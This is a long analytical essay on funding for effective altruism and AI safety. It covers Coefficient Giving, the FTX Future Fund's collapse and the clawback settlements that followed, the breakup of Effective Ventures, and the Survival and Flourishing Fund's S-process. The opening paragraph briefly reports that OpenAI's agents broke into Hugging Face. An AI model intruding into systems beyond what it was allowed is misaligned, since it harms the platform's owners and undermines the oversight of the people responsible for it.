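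Research has proved useful in ways that advocacy could not have. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Berger argues that philanthropy should build such expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators can later hire the people who have it. That is a good reason to fund some research first, but it leaves open how much. Someone still has to turn the findings into bills and persuade legislators to pass them, and American tax law makes it harder for foundations to support that work.

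Written criteria would also help less here than in most charity. Funders can score a homelessness programme by how many people it houses, but nobody knows how much a citation or a meeting with a member of Congress reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so funders who used scores might reward whatever is easiest to count. They could still publish what they hope a grant will achieve and later report whether it did. Outsiders need such reports more now that fewer people approve each grant. Coefficient Giving's public database does not yet include the 2026 grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute.

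### The charge of circular funding

Effective altruists say they want to help distant strangers, but Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that their money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Coefficient Giving's totals allow a rough test of this claim.

Coefficient Giving gave a little over $1 billion in 2025. About 40% went to AI safety ($351 million) and to preventing pandemics and other biological threats ($65 million). In 2026 it is on track to give $2 billion, with nearly 60% going to AI (over $1 billion) and biosecurity (more than $150 million). So the share going to fields full of effective altruists has grown, as Jacobin's argument implies. But funding for other work, mostly in areas such as global health and farm animal welfare, has grown too, from about $600 million to perhaps $850 million. The Against Malaria Foundation received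 its largest grant ever from Coefficient Giving in August 2026, and is spending it on mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The charge is stronger within AI safety. Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, which recommends grantmaking at Coefficient Giving as a career. It also funds BlueDot, which trains newcomers and has taken over Coefficient Giving's grants for people changing careers. The evaluators at Lightcone Commons include the heads of organisations that need donations. The danger is that a mistaken idea can influence training, hiring and funding without anyone involved doubting it. These ties don't mean that the work is bad or that anyone is enriching friends, and some people in a small field will always know each other.

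Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, similarly argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to oppose them. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Coefficient Giving now avoids one conflict of interest by donating to charity any shares it acquires in AI companies, as the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains, but this does not remove personal ties to those companies.

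### Did donors manufacture the field?

Jacobin attacks the movement from the left. On the right, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) traces the claim to research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. Weiss-Blatt argued that a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. She said Open Philanthropy was by far the largest source. A later version of her map puts the total at $2.9 billion.

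A total of that size is plausible. Trace, a database Manifund launched in August 2026, records $3.5 billion of AI safety funding since 2007, from more than 800 funders. But neither number measures spending on public opinion. Fortune describes Weiss-Blatt's first figure as covering efforts "to study or mitigate" the risk, which would include laboratory research, scholarships and academic papers as well as campaigns. It also combined many years of giving by donors who did not all want the same policies, one of whom went bankrupt in 2022. If the $2.9 billion was compiled in the same way, it reflects the growth of the whole field and is a poor guide to how much anyone spent on persuading voters.

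The critics are right that a few donors built much of the field. Berger told Smith that research groups such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Depending on donors doesn't make their findings false, any more than it would for cancer research. Open Philanthropy also made grants to speed up scientific and technological progress, so it didn't fund only people who fear technology.

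*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated effort, through a network of political funds, charities and research groups, to win public support for a government-imposed AI slowdown. Organisations that share funders and goals often coordinate, and voters should know who pays for the campaigns they see. But proving that a campaign existed doesn't prove that it created the opinions it hoped to spread. That would also require evidence of what people thought beforehand, and of whether those the campaign reached changed their minds more than others did.

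The AI industry has run its own campaign through Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most regulation of AI. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Three weeks before the November 2026 elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that voters wanted AI regulated. Political funds on the safety side had become a major force by then, so they may have contributed to this. But eight states sued OpenAI over harm to children that same week, and parents would probably have worried about that without Moskovitz's funding.

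## The FTX Future Fund and Effective Ventures: sudden money and a shared legal home

In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the Future Fund. For nine months it rivalled Open Philanthropy as the largest source of money for work on existential risk, until FTX went bankrupt in November. The Future Fund's grantees had no notice, unlike the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear grantees, who had received years of notice and a closing programme. Some Future Fund grantees later had to return money they had already spent.

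### A fund built to spend quickly

The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation. Bankman-Fried provided most of the foundation's money, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made large contributions. Bankman-Fried had decided at 20 to "earn to give", the effective altruist term for making money in order to donate it. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) describes the team's plan to give at least $100 million that year, and the team thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The team was most interested in projects that could eventually use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

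Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had come from Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan worked with him from the launch. Beckstead and MacAskill were also trustees of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed many of effective altruism's main organisations and accepted FTX money for them. So although the fund brought a second fortune into the field, its staff had much the same outlook as Open Philanthropy's.

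The team wanted to learn how a very rich donor could give money away fast without a large staff. It tried three methods: a three-week open call in which anyone could apply, a regranting programme like the one Manifund now runs, and grants that staff found and made themselves. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by mid-June, less than four months after the launch. That was nearly three times what private donors spent on nuclear issues in a year.

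| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 |

Staff therefore gave out more than half the money through ordinary grantmaking. The largest category was effective altruism, with $34 million, ahead of biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) and AI ($20 million). Jacobin's later accusation that effective altruists mostly fund each other fits these figures better than it fits Coefficient Giving's totals.

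Regranting was the most unusual part. The programme began with 21 regrantors, according to the FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022), and grew to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff usually approved a recommendation within 72 hours, after checking mainly for harmful side effects and conflicts of interest. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects. This gave them reason to spend and to choose projects the staff would like, but more than half had made no grants by June. The regrantors seem to have contributed information more than a different point of view. Beckstead and colleagues thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement, but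 would not have known about most of the opportunities.

The open call disappointed the team. Over 1,700 people and organisations applied and the fund accepted 4% of them. Each dollar granted this way took more than twice as much staff time as a dollar of regranting. Few founders from outside the movement proposed new projects. Applicants had three weeks, which is little time for someone with a full-time job to hear of a new fund and plan an organisation, so the deadline may explain this better than a lack of interested founders.

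### Hiring and plans during the boom

The money changed some people's careers quickly. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a job at a law firm. It made more than 30 grants for training or a change of career, the smallest for $1,450. More than 20 others paid university students $3,000 to $20,000 for summer research, mostly on AI safety. Another grant of up to $490,000 let as many as 100 students spend nine weeks studying machine learning and its dangers.

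The Future Fund listed "increased compensation", alongside fellowships and prizes, among the ways it hoped to draw professionals and academics into this work. Other employers in the field probably had to offer more as well, because people could now find well-paid work at short notice, although the fund reported only on its own grants.

Existing organisations also made bigger plans. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened an events venue in Berkeley called Lighthaven, which costs it $1 million a year in interest. FTX never paid for the venue directly but encouraged Lightcone to "expand aggressively", according to Lightcone's fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Longview Philanthropy received $15 million to regrant, partly for nuclear weapons policy. Longview was looking for new funders for its nuclear work that December, probably because it had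 lost FTX's support.

Few grantees had much reason to expect fraud, but as they took on staff, students and a mortgage, they could have noticed that the donor's wealth was almost entirely in one young company and the cryptocurrency market around it.

### November 2022 from the grantees' side

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. It had let Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, spend its customers' deposits, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. The Future Fund's team resigned, and the fund shut down the same month, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for the regrantors' first six months, and any of it they had not yet spent was gone.

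Some organisations had counted on this money. Zachary Robinson, who took over the American half of Effective Ventures in January 2023, admits in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that some of the charity's projects had already spent money they expected from FTX but never received. Because the projects shared one charity, they had in effect been spending its general funds, which nobody had allocated to them. Effective Ventures had no procedure for a project that ran out of money.

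Grantees who had been paid also risked having to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets an estate sue to recover what a firm gave away in the two years before it failed, and state laws often cover a longer period. The estate must prove either that the firm made the payment with actual intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, or that the firm was insolvent when it paid and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return.

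The second route is especially hard on charities. A supplier that acted honestly can keep its payment because it delivered goods worth roughly that much, but a charity usually gives its donor nothing that creditors could sell. The charity cannot defend itself by showing that it spent the grant as the donor wished. In 1998 Congress protected ordinary gifts to churches and charities, but only if they came from individuals who did not intend to defraud anyone. Gifts that a company made in the months before it collapsed amid fraud meet neither condition.

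Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thinks the law is "kind of broken" and points out that judges who felt obliged to rule against nonprofits have called on Congress to change it. A commenter replied that a charity has at least had some use of the money, whereas the firm's victims got nothing for it. The commenter added that if Congress shortened the period for charities, owners of failing firms would have a reason to give money to good causes before their creditors could reach it. The reply seems right for FTX, which made the payments to Lightcone within about eight months of going bankrupt. Habryka's complaint is more persuasive for small charities that received modest gifts over many years.

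In the end, FTX's customers did not need the charities' money very much. Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024), quoting the New York Times, reports that FTX had invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, and that the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million. Effective Ventures' total repayment was about 3% of that amount. But the estate could not have known this when it began pursuing grantees. Customers also missed most of the later rise in bitcoin's price.

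### Who paid what

In November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement with the American half of Effective Ventures, as Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. Habryka drew attention to the motion in *Habryka's quick takes*, where readers discussed its details. The charity had received $22.54 million in 2022 and about $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019. It agreed to return all the 2022 money, and FTX's estate dropped its claim to the rest. One reader thought the older claims were weak because most of that money had been given more than four years before FTX failed, and Alameda might still have been solvent in 2018.

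Most of the $22.54 million had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, which gave scholarships to high-school students, and about $750,000 each was for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund. The British half of Effective Ventures returned a further $4,246,503, bringing the total to $26,786,503, according to Robinson (2023) in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Robinson assured donors that new gifts would not go towards the settlement. The money had come either from FTX or from a donor who agreed to this use of it. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy, which had funded the field for longer than FTX had.

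Lightcone fought the FTX estate for longer. It had received about $4 million in grants and had spent or committed nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Habryka says every lawyer he interviewed told him not to answer the estate's messages yet, which he now thinks was probably bad advice. The estate sued in May 2024. PacerMonitor's copy of the court docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the Center for Applied Rationality as the first defendant because the charity was then Lightcone's fiscal sponsor.

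Lightcone returned around half of its FTX money and spent another 15% of it on lawyers. Fighting the claim cost less than repaying everything, as Effective Ventures did, but it took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. Jaan Tallinn helped provide $1.7 million for the settlement, mostly as an advance on future donations, so half of what Lightcone would otherwise receive through the Survival and Flourishing Fund went towards repaying it. Open Philanthropy refused to contribute to the settlement. Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million and survived 2023 partly on gifts of $1 million each from the cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb.

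The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, settled by returning all of its FTX funds. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large manager of donor-advised funds, settled in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024) puts the combined proceeds of the two settlements at about $21 million. Evolve Bank owed $12.77 million of that, so the foundation's share was probably around $8 million.

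People with small grants mostly had less to fear. According to the motion to approve the Effective Ventures settlement, suing many of the smaller recipients of regrants would be uneconomical, and those recipients might have extra defences because the money had passed through another charity first. The Future Fund had made 119 grants of under $50,000, totalling only $2 million, and the estate could easily have spent more than that on legal fees to recover them.

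### One charity for a dozen projects

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as a legal home for two young projects, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. It was then called the Centre for Effective Altruism, a name that later passed to one of the projects inside it. By November 2022 it also housed Longview, BlueDot Impact, EA Funds, the magazine Asterisk, the conference venue Wytham Abbey and several others. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had left Oxford in 2021, was also legally part of it.

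Effective Ventures was the projects' fiscal sponsor, which let new organisations start quickly. It consisted of two linked charities, one British and one American, so a project could employ people and receive tax-deductible gifts in both countries. Sharing the back office also saved money.

But the back office had not grown with the projects, whose combined budget exceeded $100 million. Robinson recounts that neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer trustees made the executive decisions. The only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in Britain. Nobody had agreed what would happen if one project endangered the others, although the boards had begun to discuss reforms.

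Effective Ventures' projects were legally part of a single charity in each country. If one project accepted money from a donor who turned out to be a fraud, the donor's bankruptcy estate had a claim against the whole charity, which exposed its other projects too. FTX's payments to Effective Ventures in 2022 were no more than about a quarter of the projects' combined budget, so most projects could probably have survived losing the donor. But the legal threat extended to all of them, so lawyers restricted what anyone at any project could say about FTX, including people whose work had nothing to do with it.

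An analyst using resource dependence theory would have looked at each project's funders and found several projects reasonably diversified. The analyst would also have identified the fiscal sponsor as a resource that none of the projects could quickly replace, though the projects seem to have regarded it mainly as a convenience.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

On 19 November 2022, the British half of Effective Ventures reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The charity still held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money. The Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later and published its findings in May 2024.

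The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They set the FTX money aside, obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency in case the funds were the proceeds of crime, and kept Beckstead and MacAskill out of every decision about FTX.

The Commission was more critical of the years before FTX's collapse. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and MacAskill advised the Future Fund, so it was not always clear whether they were acting for the charity or for its donor. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts of interest when they joined the board. The charity had financial rules but did not follow them consistently as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee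 had acted against the charity's interests, or that anyone had mishandled a conflict over FTX's gifts.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed this as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is fair but incomplete. The Commission also found that the charity's lack of a formal process for identifying conflicts of interest had exposed it to risk, although no problems arose in practice.

### Breaking up

Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that all its projects would become independent, with their own boards and staff. Most of them wanted this. Separate charities aren't exposed to each other's lawsuits, and each can decide how much risk to take and which donors to accept. A board that supervises only one organisation can also give it more attention. Robinson had found that Effective Ventures' trustees gave far more time than is usual at a nonprofit, but had so many projects to oversee that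 each got less than usual.

By then, both boards had changed completely. The charity had hired chief executives, lawyers and experienced finance staff, and it now checked the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Robinson still thinks fiscal sponsors are useful and would like someone to start a better one. Small projects in particular now have to run their own payroll and accounts, or find a sponsor outside the movement.

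The projects are now legally separate, but many still share a major donor, Coefficient Giving. If it had to stop funding them, they would all lose money at the same time, as they did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, but none would be liable for another's debts.

### What people knew about Bankman-Fried

Effective Ventures paid the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz held dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The investigation and related legal work cost over $750,000. Effective Ventures has not published the details, citing confidences and legal privilege.

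That answers the most serious accusation, but not the milder one that leading effective altruists should have been more wary of Bankman-Fried. Time magazine reported in March 2023 that his former colleagues at Alameda had warned some of them, including MacAskill and Beckstead, from 2018 onwards that he was dishonest and a reckless manager. Someone could have heard these warnings without knowing about the stolen deposits, but they may still have been a reason to be more reluctant to take his money, hold positions with both the charity and its donor, or let him become the movement's best-known donor. Robinson (2023) concedes that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern".

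Robinson's main defence is that no reasonable check by a charity would have caught the fraud. The screening service Effective Ventures now uses relies mostly on existing legal cases and press reports, so it would have found little on Bankman-Fried in early 2022. Finding the missing deposits would have required at least an expert audit of FTX. The argument is convincing about the fraud, but Effective Ventures is now also more willing to refuse money because of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and the reported warnings would have mattered under that rule.

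When the fund launched, administrators at several universities asked for its full name, address and charitable status before they would process applications. One at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm that the FTX Foundation was a registered 501(c)(3), which state tax law and its own policy required. Some users of the Effective Altruism Forum downvoted a similar request from Santa Cruz. These checks would not have exposed FTX, but the administrators making them had no stake in the donor's reputation.

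The people under criticism said little in public for months, although the movement prided itself on arguing in the open. MacAskill tried repeatedly to publish something, but the charity's lawyers strongly advised against allowing it, partly because of the investigation. In the first weeks, staff needed central approval for any public comment on FTX. Robinson thinks the policy may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but also that it was too strict, lasted longer than anyone expected and lost prominent effective altruists a good deal of trust.

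### The name as an asset and a liability

Before November 2022, the name "effective altruism" was very useful to the organisations that used it. People who had read MacAskill or joined a university group already understood the purpose of a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism or a gift to Giving What We Can. The name also helped Bankman-Fried, an unusually rich young man in a distrusted industry, seem to want the money for other people.

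After FTX collapsed, every organisation had to decide whether to keep using the effective altruism label. The projects inside Effective Ventures had never agreed on this. Some wanted to promote effective altruism openly, while others did little public outreach and left it out of their branding. Separating from Effective Ventures let each project choose for itself. Even Coefficient Giving, which is outside Effective Ventures, is wary of the label.

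Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, have also distanced themselves from effective altruism, but ties remain. Transformer notes that Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge, and that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer also found that organisations hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff still think about FTX, although a bankruptcy estate would have no comparable claim on gifts from honestly earned shares.

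Others in the field have worried less about the association. In 2026 Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, a Future Fund donor and former head of Alameda, who had pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried.

By late 2026, critics were attacking effective altruism more over AI than over FTX. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP, gives several examples. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", the Daily Caller wrote of an "AI Doomsday Cartel", and a White House memo accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". An organisation lobbying for AI regulation in Washington now has two reasons to avoid the label, the FTX collapse in 2022 and the current dispute over AI.

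The Centre for Effective Altruism, which Robinson now heads, has chosen to explain itself more. Robinson told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" to be misunderstood, and that the attention since the summer is an opportunity because people are curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader also makes damage harder to contain. When FTX failed, nobody had the authority to speak for effective altruism, and the people best placed to try were under legal advice to keep quiet.

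Robinson believes the effective altruism movement is recovering, and mentions attendance at a conference in New York in October. A full conference suggests that people who already like the movement have regained some confidence, which matters for hiring. It is weak evidence of what officials, journalists or voters think, and their opinion matters more to the policy groups.

Robinson also told AFP that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, since global health has received much more money than AI for many years. That is probably true over the movement's whole history, but Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, expects to spend over half of its 2026 total on AI, so this reply to critics is getting weaker.

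## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: many evaluators for a few donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants since 2019, mostly from Jaan Tallinn. It relies on outside judges, who argue with each other and compete for the money before any donor commits it. The FTX Future Fund also relied on outside judges, but it gave more than 100 regrantors separate budgets, and its staff approved most of what they recommended.

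### Jaan Tallinn as a donor

Tallinn, the Skype developer who also backed MIRI and the Cambridge centre, has published his giving priorities. According to Manifund's summary, they include ways to restrict AI, such as liability laws, speed limits, veto committees and off-switches. But he also cooperates with companies he would restrict. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him as a supporter of a research fund of over $10 million, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2026 he promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting security inspections between frontier AI companies.

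About $29 million of the $34.33 million the fund allocated in 2025 went to work on AI, and about $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to other subjects, including fertility and forecasting. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) describes Tallinn's method as recruiting people he respects, with differing views of the world, and giving them a lot of latitude. The work funded this way ranges from longevity research to advocacy for the legal rights of rivers.

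The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed $2.01 million in its first round, in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2026 total is about $64 million. Every completed round has distributed at least as much as the estimate published beforehand, and most have distributed more, perhaps because Tallinn hears the evaluators' arguments before deciding how much to give.

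### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, where S stands for simulation. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), an organisation of about ten people, runs the process and builds its software.

Applicants first ask for a Speculation Grant, a quick award from one of about 40 people who each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an applicant normally needs to persuade one of these people to get into the round. Applicants keep the Speculation Grant even if the evaluators later recommend a smaller sum, and receive the difference if they recommend a larger one.

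The evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, then write a marginal value function for each applicant they assess, showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. An algorithm takes the evaluators in turn and allocates money according to their functions (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, have $300,000 each, and the algorithm allocates $100,000 at a time, starting with A. They have given three applicants these values:

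| Applicant | A's value for the first, second and third $100,000 | B's value for the first, second and third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 3, 1 |
| Y | 7, 5, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 3 |

On each turn, the algorithm gives $100,000 to the applicant for whom that evaluator now puts the highest value on more money.

| Turn | Evaluator | Grant | Value to that evaluator |
|---:|---|---|---:|
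| 1 | A | X's first $100,000 | 10 |
| 2 | B | Z's first $100,000 | 9 |
| 3 | A | Y's first $100,000 | 7 |
| 4 | B | Z's second $100,000 | 8 |
| 5 | A | X's second $100,000 | 6 |
| 6 | B | Z's third $100,000 | 3 |

X ends up with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $300,000. The last turn depends on what A has already funded. B values X's first $100,000 at 4 and Z's third at 3, but A has already paid for X's first two steps. B values X's third $100,000 at only 1, so B's money goes to Z.

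In a real round, the evaluators' budgets are not fixed in advance. Funders also write value functions, rating how useful it would be to give each evaluator another dollar, and these determine the budgets. The evaluators see a simulated result, vote on which applicants to discuss, meet, and change their numbers if someone persuades them. An evaluator who argues well can therefore win a larger budget as well as change other evaluators' minds.

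The evaluators have a great deal of influence over Tallinn's money but cannot commit it, and the funders can still depart from the result of the process. In 2023 the process led to a recommendation of $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already given the group $1 million on his own decision.

### One enthusiast is enough

Evaluator A thought Z was worthless, yet Z received half the money. If both evaluators had needed to approve every grant, Z would have received nothing. The fund intends this, and says the process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone likes a little.

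The rule helps new or unusual projects, which committees tend to reject because a member always has a doubt. B may also know something about Z's field that A does not. A loses nothing from B's choice, since A still controls half the budget.

But the rule also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of twelve evaluators has an independent 5% chance of badly overrating it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Discussion should reduce this risk, because the others can explain what the enthusiast has missed. Funders can also give little money to an evaluator whose judgement they distrust. Neither safeguard works well if the harm is hard to foresee.

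Evaluators who object to a grant can publicly disendorse it, and the fund warns readers by marking the grant with an asterisk for each objector. These objections do not block the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio, which has two asterisks.

The fund has partly corrected for enthusiasm by adding an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's value functions. In the example, an average evaluator with all $600,000 would give each applicant $200,000. In practice, this helps organisations that many people like but nobody ranks first. FAR AI, a safety research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 in 2025 through the artificial evaluator, which accounted for about 10% of the money that year and 16% in 2026.

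### The 2026 round

In its main 2026 round, the fund recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations. Tallinn, the only funder in 2025, is paying $34.10 million, and Dustin Moskovitz is paying the other $29.03 million. The round had three groups of evaluators, called tracks, and the results were very different from what the fund had expected.

| Source of the recommendations | Estimate | Recommended |
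|---|---:|---:|
| Freedom Track, three evaluators | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Main Track, six evaluators | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Fairness Track, three evaluators | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no separate estimate | $10.40 million |
| **Total** | **$14–28 million** | **$63.13 million** |

The Freedom Track's official subject is how to avoid concentrations of authority and use AI to strengthen human freedom, but evaluators may fund applications from any track. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, again far above a $2–4 million estimate, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the evaluators together. The track totals are therefore better evidence of whose judgement Tallinn and Moskovitz trusted than of which subjects they preferred. In 2026 nearly half the money followed the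 recommendations of three of the twelve evaluators.

A Main Track evaluator criticised the round in *SFF is very suboptimal*, written while the funders were still deciding. SFC had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. In one task, evaluators had an hour to glance at some 150 to 200 applications and score each from 0 to 4. The software had many bugs and sometimes deleted notes. The evaluator read no application in full and thought colleagues often relied on AI summaries. Applicants had to fill in an unusually long form and wait five months.

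Some of the complaints concern the mathematics. One experienced evaluator had entered functions implying that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and changed them when the critic objected. The algorithm could not detect the mistake and would have limited funding for the strongest applicants. The critic suspected that several people had also misunderstood the settings for matching donations. Still, the critic estimated that the fund's grants probably produce over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget.

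A colleague from the same round endorsed the criticism. SFC disputed parts of it, replying that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications and that it had fixed a bug affecting three of them within a day. It also found four damaged notes in its records and offered to restore them. It defended the long form by arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. That seems right, but the long form also puts off good applicants who are short of time.

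Few foundations face public attacks from someone who has just helped choose their grants. The fund's evaluators are temporary and free to publish their own assessments, so they have less to lose than a salaried grantmaker. Even so, the colleague who endorsed the post was waiting to write about the problem that worried them most, because the fund had suggested holding off until it settled its policy in September.

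### Who can refuse a grant

No evaluator can block another's choice, but SFC can decline to process it, as it did with some recommended applications in 2026. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the round had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions".

Some of the confusion was about a new panel of nine outside organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC asked the panel for a positive, negative or neutral opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose possible harms were disputed. Early messages to evaluators wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. Ashkie took responsibility for the error and said that the panel's opinions were only advice.

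Asking more people about a risky grant is a sensible way to guard against a lone enthusiast getting it funded. But SFC invited organisations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before. Of the four that agreed to be named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation received recommendations in 2025. The invited organisations may be judging rivals for the same money. SFC keeps their opinions confidential so that they can speak freely, which means an unsuccessful applicant will not learn whether a competitor opposed it.

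SFC also says it does not want to work with people who call for violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. The rule on violence is fairly clear, but the second rule requires SFC to predict how the public will react. It could cover much ordinary campaigning, since any campaign that alarms people about AI will anger someone. This second rule matters most to protest groups, even though Tallinn shares some of their aims. The Main Track critic also complained about confusing rules meant to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money.

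The funders can refuse even after a recommendation has been announced. In October 2026, the fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, a researcher it had supported in 2025, over public statements, three days after the announcement. An applicant may therefore need only one supportive evaluator to win a recommendation, but the organiser or the funders can still stop the payment.

### Evaluators who know the applicants

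Experts in a small field usually know the people they are judging. The S-process has had rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest, but it relies heavily on openness among the participants. Evaluators can read each other's notes and ask questions, and a funder who suspects an evaluator of favouritism can reduce that evaluator's budget.

In the 2025 round, MIRI was an applicant while its president, Nate Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six Main Track evaluators. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million, but only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track, and the rest came from the Freedom Track. Soares and Bourgon may have stood aside, or others may have met MIRI's needs first. Either way, there is no sign in the published figures that the two steered much money to their own employer.

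Outsiders can make this kind of check only because the fund publishes the evaluators' names and the amounts from each track. Three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 and two of the twelve in 2026 chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them for ties. Having evaluators abstain from decisions about their own employers would not remove the influence of friendship, shared housing or a common view of what matters, which are more widespread in this field than ties of employment.

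### Lightcone Commons and Manifund

Oliver Habryka, whose team had helped to build the S-process software, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a faster version open to more funders. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount. Habryka first expected a round of $15–25 million, and the platform's later estimate was about twice that.

Lightcone Commons does not require evaluators to look at every application, and it considers people who have not applied. Another difference is that funders and evaluators who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. The reason, according to Lightcone Commons, is that every funder of a charity would like to go last, because others may have paid by then.

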